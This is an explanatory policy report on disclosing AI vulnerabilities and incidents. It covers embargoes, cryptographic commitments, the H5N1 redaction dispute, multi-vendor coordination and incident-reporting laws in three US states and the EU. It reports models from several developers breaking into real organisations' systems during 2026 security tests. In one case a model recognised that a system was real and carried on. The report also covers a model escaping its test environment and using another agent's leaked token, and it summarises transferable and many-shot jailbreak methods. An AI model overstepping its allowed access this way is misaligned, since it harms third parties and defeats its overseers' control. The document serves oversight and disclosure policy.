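Reviewers also have limits. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* shows that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results can end it. A government can also silence its own reviewer, as the United States did with an order that stopped CAISI's public reports. And readers may see only a short summary of a long investigation. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sections on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers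 intend) and on how well people can monitor the model run to about 50 pages, while the outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, take up only about three.

A short summary is still useful if the reviewer states which version of the model it tested, what access it had, how long it worked and what it could not examine. The reviewer should also state whether the developer could edit or veto the text. Without these facts, "independent experts found no serious problem" could describe months of work with full access or an afternoon with the public chatbot.

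A cryptographic commitment solves a different problem, which is how to prove later that a secret document existed and has not changed. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file or construct a second file with the same hash. The finder takes the secret report *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes only the result:

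c = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces. When the embargo ends, the finder reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published *c*. A jailbreak prompt may be short, so without the random number an attacker could hash millions of likely prompts and see whether one matched.

Someone in Pliny's position could publish a commitment on the day of the announcement. If the finder later released the prompt, everyone would know that it had existed in July and was not written after the developer's next mistake. A finder can also commit to the outline and the exact prompt separately, then reveal only the outline. Developers could use the same method to commit to their test questions and danger threshold before running a test. Once the results came in, a reviewer could confirm that neither had changed.

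The commitment doesn't show that the document is true. A person could commit to a worthless prompt, or publish a hundred commitments to different claims and later reveal only the one that proved correct. Numbering the commitments and promising to reveal them all makes this selective disclosure harder. Only a witness or the developer's own records can establish whether the jailbreak worked on the date claimed. Commitments are therefore most useful when a reviewer has also seen the contents.

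### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011, when two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The natural virus rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed nearly 60% of the people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

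In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. A pandemic could be catastrophic, and the board did not think most readers needed the exact methods and mutations. It wanted the government to arrange to share them privately with health officials and scientists who had a legitimate need. The board could only advise, and the editors of *Science* said they would cooperate only if there was a workable plan for sharing the details this way.

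Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the details with selected scientists in time. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, store the details securely and stop hundreds of recipients from passing them on. Restricted sharing was also legally harder than open publication. US export controls generally exempt openly published research, but they can apply when scientists share restricted details with selected foreigners. Freedom-of-information law might also have forced federal agencies to release documents they held. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

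The board reversed its advice in March, after reading revised versions of the papers and hearing new evidence. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the virus seemed less dangerous than many had feared. The board judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. It also gave more weight to the benefits of publishing. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the mutations in samples from infected birds, and countries that supplied samples expected to share in the findings. The board's members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, but voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the board had heard a one-sided case. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science*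 published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal doesn't show that redaction was wrong in principle. The board changed its mind partly because it first had an incomplete understanding of the danger, which is a reason to set a review date for any decision to withhold a finding. Its original plan also failed because the people who could use the details were scattered across the world's flu laboratories. The people who most need the exact prompt for a jailbreak mostly work at a few AI companies, so sharing it privately should be easier.

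Evidence that a model can help with biological weapons is a harder case. A government laboratory may need the model's actual answers to judge whether they would work, and companies that make DNA to order may need to know which sequences to watch for. Some of these recipients will be abroad, so export controls could again restrict sharing. A developer that intends to share such evidence privately should decide who will receive it, how they will store it and which licences it needs before a test produces any.

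## Who must tell other companies and the people harmed?

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a finder who reports it to only one developer may leave the others unwarned. Developers also use the same outside testers, software and cloud services, so one supplier's mistake can affect many of them. Few rules specify who should pass a warning on. In summer 2026, four AI companies publicly disclosed the same problem with the same contractor on four different dates over seven weeks.

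### Why one finding often concerns several companies

Jailbreaks can transfer between models, probably because developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed attack prompts on open-weight models, whose internals they could examine. Many of the prompts also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, but few worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. A finder whose jailbreak works on one model therefore can't tell from that which others are vulnerable. Testing them all would break several more companies' usage policies, so it is usually better to let each developer test its own models.

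That works only if the developers hear about the jailbreak. Recipients rarely pass reports on, and Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to send flaws affecting several developers. A finder who has signed an NDA with one developer may not be free to warn another.

Shared suppliers create the same problem even without a jailbreak. The flaw in Artifactory that let OpenAI's model out of its test environment in July also mattered to every other company using that product. Sometimes two developers each hold part of the explanation for one event. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during a test by Britain's AISI, used a login token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

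### How multi-party coordination works

When a software vulnerability affects several vendors, CERT/CC generally works through these steps:

1. It checks the finder's report and draws up a list of vendors whose products might be affected.
2. It contacts them privately and invites them into a shared case on its platform, VINCE, where they can read the report and talk to the finder and each other.
3. Each vendor tests its own products and states whether they are affected. Vendors may also name suppliers or customers who should join the case.
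4. The participants work on fixes and try to agree on a publication date.
5. CERT/CC publishes a note that lists each vendor's status, including those that never replied.

CERT/CC has also proposed Vultron, a protocol that would let organisations coordinate a case without all using the same platform. Vultron records whether each participant has received the report, judged it valid and agreed to work on it. It separately records whether an embargo is proposed, in force, being renegotiated or over. It also tracks whether each vendor knows about the flaw, has a fix ready and has deployed the fix. Finally, it tracks whether the public knows about the flaw, whether a working exploit is public and whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

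A vendor can't prepare a fix before it knows about the flaw, or deploy a fix before preparing it, so the vendor questions have only four possible sets of answers. The remaining questions have eight, which gives 32 possible situations for each vendor. Whether a flaw has been fixed often has no single answer, because one developer may have blocked a jailbreak while another has not yet read the report.

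If participants want embargoes of different lengths, Vultron starts with the shortest and treats the longer ones as requests for an extension, so an embargo is in force while they negotiate. The embargo ends for everybody once the flaw is public or attackers are exploiting it.

Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models, and the companies need 5, 12 and 40 days to block it. If they all wait for the slowest, the public hears nothing for 40 days. If the fastest publishes the method on day 5, the second company's model is exposed for another week and the third's for another five weeks. A fixed limit, such as CERT/CC's 45 days, puts pressure on the slowest company without letting the fastest set the publication date for everyone.

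Participants may still have to announce earlier than planned. The companies dealing with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes in the Linux operating system's public code and began to work out the reason, so the companies had to announce on 3 January, before some fixes were ready.

Fixes to hosted models stay private, so only the announcement has to wait. A fast developer can protect its own model at once without exposing a slower competitor's.

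The risk of a leak can rise quickly as participants join. If each participant had an independent 2% chance of leaking the method, the overall risk would be about 10% with 5 participants and 33% with 20. The 2% figure is only illustrative, but the growing risk is a reason for coordinators to withhold the exact prompt from participants who don't need it, such as some cloud providers.

### What AI developers tell one another

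AI companies were sharing some warnings before they had a formal arrangement for it. Before publishing in 2023, Zou and colleagues warned the companies whose closed models they had attacked. In 2024 Anthropic briefed other developers about "many-shot jailbreaking", which exploits the large amount of text newer models can read at once, and then published its research. In both cases the finders decided whom to warn, so they could easily have left out a smaller developer with the same weakness.

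The Frontier Model Forum announced a more formal arrangement in March 2025, under which its member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This would include a jailbreak that works on several members' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to routinely exchange jailbreak data and successful defences, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

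Little is publicly known about how much the companies use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for this information to be published. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, how many companies received each one and how long they took to respond, without describing any method. Even if members warn each other often, a developer that is not a member may have the same flaw and receive no warning.

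### Four companies and one contractor

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for leading developers, often before release. In some of its exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's simulated network. The models could reach the internet, although they should not have been able to, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the Google incident happened in May.

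Nobody seems to have noticed Anthropic's incidents until OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records for anything similar. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations whose systems its models had broken into.

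Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI's public announcement about one incident had therefore led the company to learn of another within eight days. A private report to Hugging Face alone would probably not have prompted Anthropic to search.

Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In Anthropic's case, the first warning evidently went from Anthropic to Irregular. The companies have given the following dates.

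| Company | Learned of the problem | Told the affected organisations | Told authorities | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 27 July, but had reached only two of three by 30 July | Not stated | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | Told, but no date given | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | No date given | Not stated | 5 August |
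| Google | Late July, from Irregular | Told, but no date given | Not stated | 18 September |
| Irregular | 27 July, from Anthropic | Told, but no date given | Not stated | 14 August, in its own account |

Meta's date comes from Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The date of Irregular's account comes from Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to the contractor.

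The companies may have told the authorities privately, so the column on authorities doesn't show that they kept quiet. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer-misuse offences, and none of them answered. Outsiders have no way to check whether the companies told the authorities.

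It is also unclear who told most of the affected organisations. OpenAI wrote that they "were notified", without saying by whom. Irregular said that it had ensured they were told. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, used similar wording in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), although Sabin reports that Adkins's team contacted the organisations itself. Only Anthropic said both who notified the organisations and on what date.

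When a developer and a contractor are both involved, each may assume that the other will notify the victims. Their contract could prevent this by stating which company must notify them and by when, and by making the other company responsible for checking. OpenAI has promised to set up clearer processes for incident notification with its outside testers. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence, such as records of what a model did.

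### Why the announcements were seven weeks apart

Google confirmed its three incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The company had felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google could point out that the model stopped once it identified the targets as real, that the three organisations had been told, and that Irregular had changed its testing. Google may also have been right that the law did not require disclosure, because the Institute for Law & AI notes that three of the four kinds of incident reportable under US state AI laws require actual harm.

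These points suggest that the incidents were minor, but they don't explain how a public statement would have put anyone at risk. Irregular had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, and Semafor reported that the company had since cut off internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a company could describe such an incident without naming the victim. If one of Google's three organisations still had an unfixed weakness in August, Google could have left out anything that pointed to it.

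Irregular gave a different reason for waiting. It explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had held back its account until after "public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their own processes. A contractor has good reason to let its customers speak first, because it may owe them confidentiality and may not know everything their models did.

But Google had not yet commented when Irregular published this. Readers of the post in August would have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers involved. Irregular may have meant only the customers in the incident it was describing, although it later confirmed that Google's incident came from the same issue. A week before the post, it had refused to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. It could have said that there were others and that it would let them identify themselves.

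Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the separate announcements also gave people the wrong idea of what had happened. The public heard about the incidents one at a time, so they looked more like four companies losing control of four models than like one badly configured test environment. This made the problem seem to lie in the models rather than in how the companies managed a supplier.

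The supplier's role only partly explains what happened, however. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. The developers were better placed than Irregular to explain why their models behaved differently, so the public needed accounts from both, preferably at about the same time.

A company that needs longer to investigate can fairly argue for delay. Anthropic's first announcement was incomplete, and according to Effort, the company raised its count from three incidents to four on 9 September. But Anthropic had warned in July that it would update its account if details changed, and that first announcement had already prompted questions to Irregular's other customers.

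Going first also draws more scrutiny. Journalists spent August asking about Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not about Google's part in this issue. If companies learn that the last to speak gets the least scrutiny, each has a reason to wait. An independent coordinator could have reduced this problem by proposing a common date. The first week of August would have been realistic, since three of the four had published by 5 August. Irregular knew which customers were involved and could have proposed a date itself, but it was poorly placed to coordinate because its own mistake was part of the story and the other participants were paying it. The Frontier Model Forum could also have coordinated, at least for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none of the accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Irregular mentions it.

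### Whether the affected organisations should have heard first

The organisations whose systems the models entered had a stronger claim to early notice than the public did, because they could act on it immediately. The two that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The owner couldn't replace the credentials or fix the weakness that had let the model in until somebody told it about the intrusion.

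Most other people could have done little with the same information in late July. Telling them first might have harmed the victims, if someone had identified an affected organisation before it could secure its systems. A private warning carries much less of that risk.

One victim may have needed to hear from several companies. According to Irregular, models from different developers targeted the same real domain. If the domain's owner heard only from Anthropic, it might have secured the system without learning that another developer still held records of a separate intrusion, possibly including copies of the owner's credentials or data. The owner needed a combined account of every intrusion, what each model took and what each company had since deleted. Irregular was probably best placed to assemble that account because it ran the tests.

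A company can put victims first without making the public wait until every one of them replies. Anthropic published three days after sending its notices, while it was still trying to reach the third organisation. This carried some risk, but waiting would have let one unresponsive organisation delay the announcement indefinitely. Anthropic limited the risk by leaving out the organisations' names and withholding most of its test records.

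Sometimes nobody can contact all the victims privately because nobody knows who they all are. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a harmful software package that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic traced one to a security company and notified the public registry that had carried the package. Its account doesn't make clear whether it identified the owners of the other 14. A public announcement could alert those owners if it included enough detail for them to check their own records.

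Google's delay is harder to judge because its statement did not include the date it told the three organisations. If Google told them in late July, its later silence mainly left the public and policymakers with incomplete information. But if Google told them only when journalists began asking, they went weeks without a warning they could have used.

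## What must developers report under AI safety laws?

Google could stay silent about its three incidents for weeks partly because AI safety laws require few reports. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report certain events to the authorities, but nearly all of those events involve harm that has already happened. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak usually doesn't have to report it as an incident until someone uses it, and the state laws often don't require a report even then.

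### What the three states count as an incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

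All three laws require every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", but only large developers face a penalty for not reporting one. For example, a start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed a reportable death would break all three laws but would not risk a fine.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

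- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth requires no actual harm, and it excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same list.

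A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

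California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so developers can't delay the deadline by waiting for certainty.

All three states shorten this deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This emergency rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If a developer discovers that a user is planning a biological attack, the rule doesn't require a call to the police, because none of the four events has happened yet.

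The reports can be brief. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The statutes don't require the developer to include the prompt an attacker used.

### What the EU counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

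A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers far more than the state laws do. One death can be enough, even if a human attacker directed the model throughout.

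The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills this in for developers that sign it ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
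- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

The deadline for the first report runs from the day the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. For example, if criminals use a model in a serious cyberattack on 1 March and the developer connects the attack to its model on 20 March, the first report is due by 25 March. If it reports that day and the incident is still unresolved, it must send an update by 22 April. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

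The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the attacker's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The AI Office may therefore receive the jailbreak itself, which makes its files more useful than a state's and more dangerous if they leak.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products are safe. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover incidents reported under Article 55. A jailbreak of a general-purpose model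 would fall under Article 73 only if it led to harm through a high-risk system built on that model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
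| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
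| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests; yearly totals from 2027 | Exempt from records requests; yearly totals from 2028 | Exempt from records requests; yearly totals from 2029 | Confidential under Article 78 | Confidential under Article 78 |

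### A universal jailbreak with no known misuse

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a leading model to help with biological weapons, and tells only the developer. The developer confirms that it works and finds no sign that anyone has misused it.

No state law requires a report. The first three kinds of incident don't apply because nobody has been hurt. The fourth doesn't apply because it covers a model that deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak the user manipulates the model. These laws put the duty to report on developers, so the researcher has none under them.

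The jailbreak isn't a serious incident in the EU either, since it hasn't led to any of the listed harms. The AI Act's introductory text says developers should consider "circumvention of safety measures" when protecting their models from attack (EU AI Act's *Recital 115*). This gives them a reason to fix a jailbreak but no duty to report it.

The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have to report near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen. However, they must update the risk report they gave the AI Office when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well do that if those reasons depended on the safeguards it defeats. The AI Office might then learn of the jailbreak, but the developer first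 decides whether it undermines those reasons enough to require an update.

The state laws do forbid the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The company could lawfully say nothing, but it could be fined if it advertised the following week that nobody had ever broken its biological safeguards.

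### The same jailbreak used in an attack

Now suppose the jailbreak also works on cyber requests, and criminals use it to get the model's help breaking into a hospital's network. The hospital cancels appointments for a week and loses $20 million, but no patient is harmed.

This is still probably not reportable in California, New York or Illinois. The loss is a fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold, and the criminals were directing the model, so it didn't act without meaningful human oversight. If one patient died, a prosecutor might argue that the developer had lost control of its model. The statutes don't define "loss of control", and the developer would reply that the model had followed its user's instructions. The developer would clearly have to report if the model had given expert help with a chemical weapon that killed 60 people.

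In the EU, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would seem to apply to the hospital attack. A developer could argue that a breach counts only if it causes one of the harms in the AI Act, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches and, under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail. But that reading would make the Code's separate deadline for breaches almost redundant, and a $20 million loss may be serious harm to property anyway, so a cautious signatory would report within five days. If a patient died as an indirect result of the attack, the developer would clearly have to report.

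Nothing published about the break-ins by Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models during testing suggests that they injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 probably required no report of harm. A company would have had to report only if its model had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

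### An internal finding of a dangerous capability

In the third case, a developer's own tests show that a new model can guide an amateur through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. This isn't an incident under any of the laws, but large developers may have to disclose it in other ways.

If a large developer releases the model, the state laws require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by release day, which it can do in a system card. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish anything, but it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. By default, these summaries are due every three months, so a finding made in early January might reach officials at the end of March. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, while New York and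 Illinois allow this only if the regulator agrees.

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has neither duty. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, but not its risk assessments. A small company could therefore find that its model can help with biological weapons and release it without telling anyone in these three states about the finding, as long as it didn't mislead them.

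In the EU, a signatory to the Code would have to describe the finding in a Model Report and send it to the regulator, the AI Office, before the model reaches the market (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). This applies to smaller companies too, but the Code allows them simpler ways to comply.

### How the redaction clauses work

The state redaction clauses apply to documents that developers publish, such as safety frameworks and system cards. A developer may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer decides what to remove and does not need a regulator's approval before publication.

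The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. For example, it might replace a paragraph about the biology test with a note that it removed the details of one laboratory step for public safety. But it only has to explain the removal "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If naming the step would help an attacker, the developer can give a vaguer reason.

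SB 53 has no procedure for an official to request the full version. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to suspect a violation. An employee might provide those grounds, because California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. New York's RAISE Act doesn't include this protection, although the state's new office can write rules that require further reporting.

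From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as a first for any state. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of published documents and judge whether the redactions were necessary, but the developer can insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies. The developer must then publish the audit report with "appropriate redactions" and send the state the same redacted copy. Illinois officials would therefore know that an independent auditor had seen the unredacted documents, but might not see them themselves.

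The EU regulator sees more than its American counterparts, but the EU public is less likely than the American public to be told that something is missing. The AI Office receives the Model Report and can ask for detailed descriptions of the tests and safeguards, so it can compare what a developer published with what the developer knew. The Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to explain what they removed.

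### Whether secrecy empties the duty

The main argument for broad redaction is that developers can't take back what they have published. Developers also usually know best which details would help an attacker. If a regulator had to approve each redaction, developers would need to send it the dangerous details before every release, and an overworked office could delay a warning for weeks.

Confidentiality may also make incident reports franker, because a developer that expects journalists to read its report will probably have its lawyers remove useful admissions. California's legislature gave a different reason for exempting these reports from public-records requests, saying that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Article 78 of the EU AI Act similarly requires authorities to protect trade secrets and public and national security. Under the Code,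 reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

Critics can reply that the developer chooses what to remove from a document that may embarrass it. A list of the attacks that a classifier fails to stop is both a security risk and bad publicity, and an outsider who sees only the redacted page can't tell which concern led to the removal. The trade-secret ground is especially easy to abuse because it protects the company rather than the public. A fine is also unlikely to deter much. For the smallest company that California can penalise, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% or more under Article 55.

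A developer that redacts a system card must still publish the rest, but the states exempt incident reports from public disclosure in full, including harmless facts such as the date and the model's name. The public gets only a yearly report with anonymised totals. If California received two reports in a year, it could say little about them without revealing which companies had filed them.

The grounds for redaction are mostly reasonable, since some test results would help attackers. It is harder to defend letting developers decide what to redact with nobody assigned to check, as in California, or keeping the existence of a fatal incident confidential after the danger has passed.

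### Filings and enforcement so far

These exemptions also make it hard to tell how well the laws are working. Nobody can use a public-records request to find out which incidents developers reported to California in 2026. The first official totals are due from 1 January 2027, and they will cover only the reports that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Enforcement should be easier to see, because California's attorney general must sue to recover a penalty.

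The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York, in preparation for its own law, had opened registration for large frontier developers, which will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate there. The state must publish a list of the companies that file one, so from January outsiders should be able to see which companies New York regards as covered, but not what those companies report.

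## What happens when one event triggers several regulators' rules?

An AI incident that falls short of the thresholds in the AI safety laws may still trigger several older laws. If attackers use a flaw in an AI assistant to copy its users' conversations, the developer may owe reports to data-protection, cybersecurity and financial regulators, and to the users. Most of these duties are compatible, although the developer may have to send similar information to several offices within a few days. A true conflict is rarer and requires both a binding order to stay silent and a reporting law with no exception for that order.

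### What each law is for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 33 requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The organisation can send the details in stages, and it can report late if it explains why. Article 34 requires it to tell the affected people "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. A jailbreak alone doesn't trigger either article, because getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot doesn't expose anyone's personal data.

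NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, aims to keep important services running. It applies to organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must report an incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The directive doesn't list AI developers, but a company that sells access to a hosted model could arguably count as a cloud provider, because the directive treats software delivered over the internet as a cloud service.

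Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities in products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The first two deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file through a Single Reporting Platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They must also tell affected users about the problem and what those users can do about it, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026).

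A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration therefore doesn't trigger the reporting deadline. The rule is less clear when an AI model exploits a flaw during a test and no person intended the attack, as happened with OpenAI's model and Artifactory in July 2026. The manufacturer could argue that there was no malicious actor, though it might still have to report a severe incident.

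US consumer-protection law has no comparable timetable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. False claims about safeguards can therefore lead to legal action, as they can under the state AI laws. FTC staff wrote in 2022 that failing to disclose a breach may also break the law if it makes harm to the affected people more likely.

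In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers from the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told the public nothing for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the attorneys general of every state, each of which has its own breach-notification law. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days. State laws usually cover names combined with items such as bank details or medical information, so a leaked chat may fall under them only if it contains such a combination.

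The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, requires a company listed in the United States to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can't unreasonably put off that decision, but it may leave out technical details that would impede its response. The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure by finding in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, then up to another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases up to 60 more. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It obtained two delays and disclosed the theft in July.

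### Is a hosted chatbot a "product"?

The CRA covers software that users run on their own devices. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on where the boundary lies doesn't mention chatbots by name. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app downloaded to a phone is a product under the guidance, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) likewise says that software that runs remotely regularly falls outside the Act.

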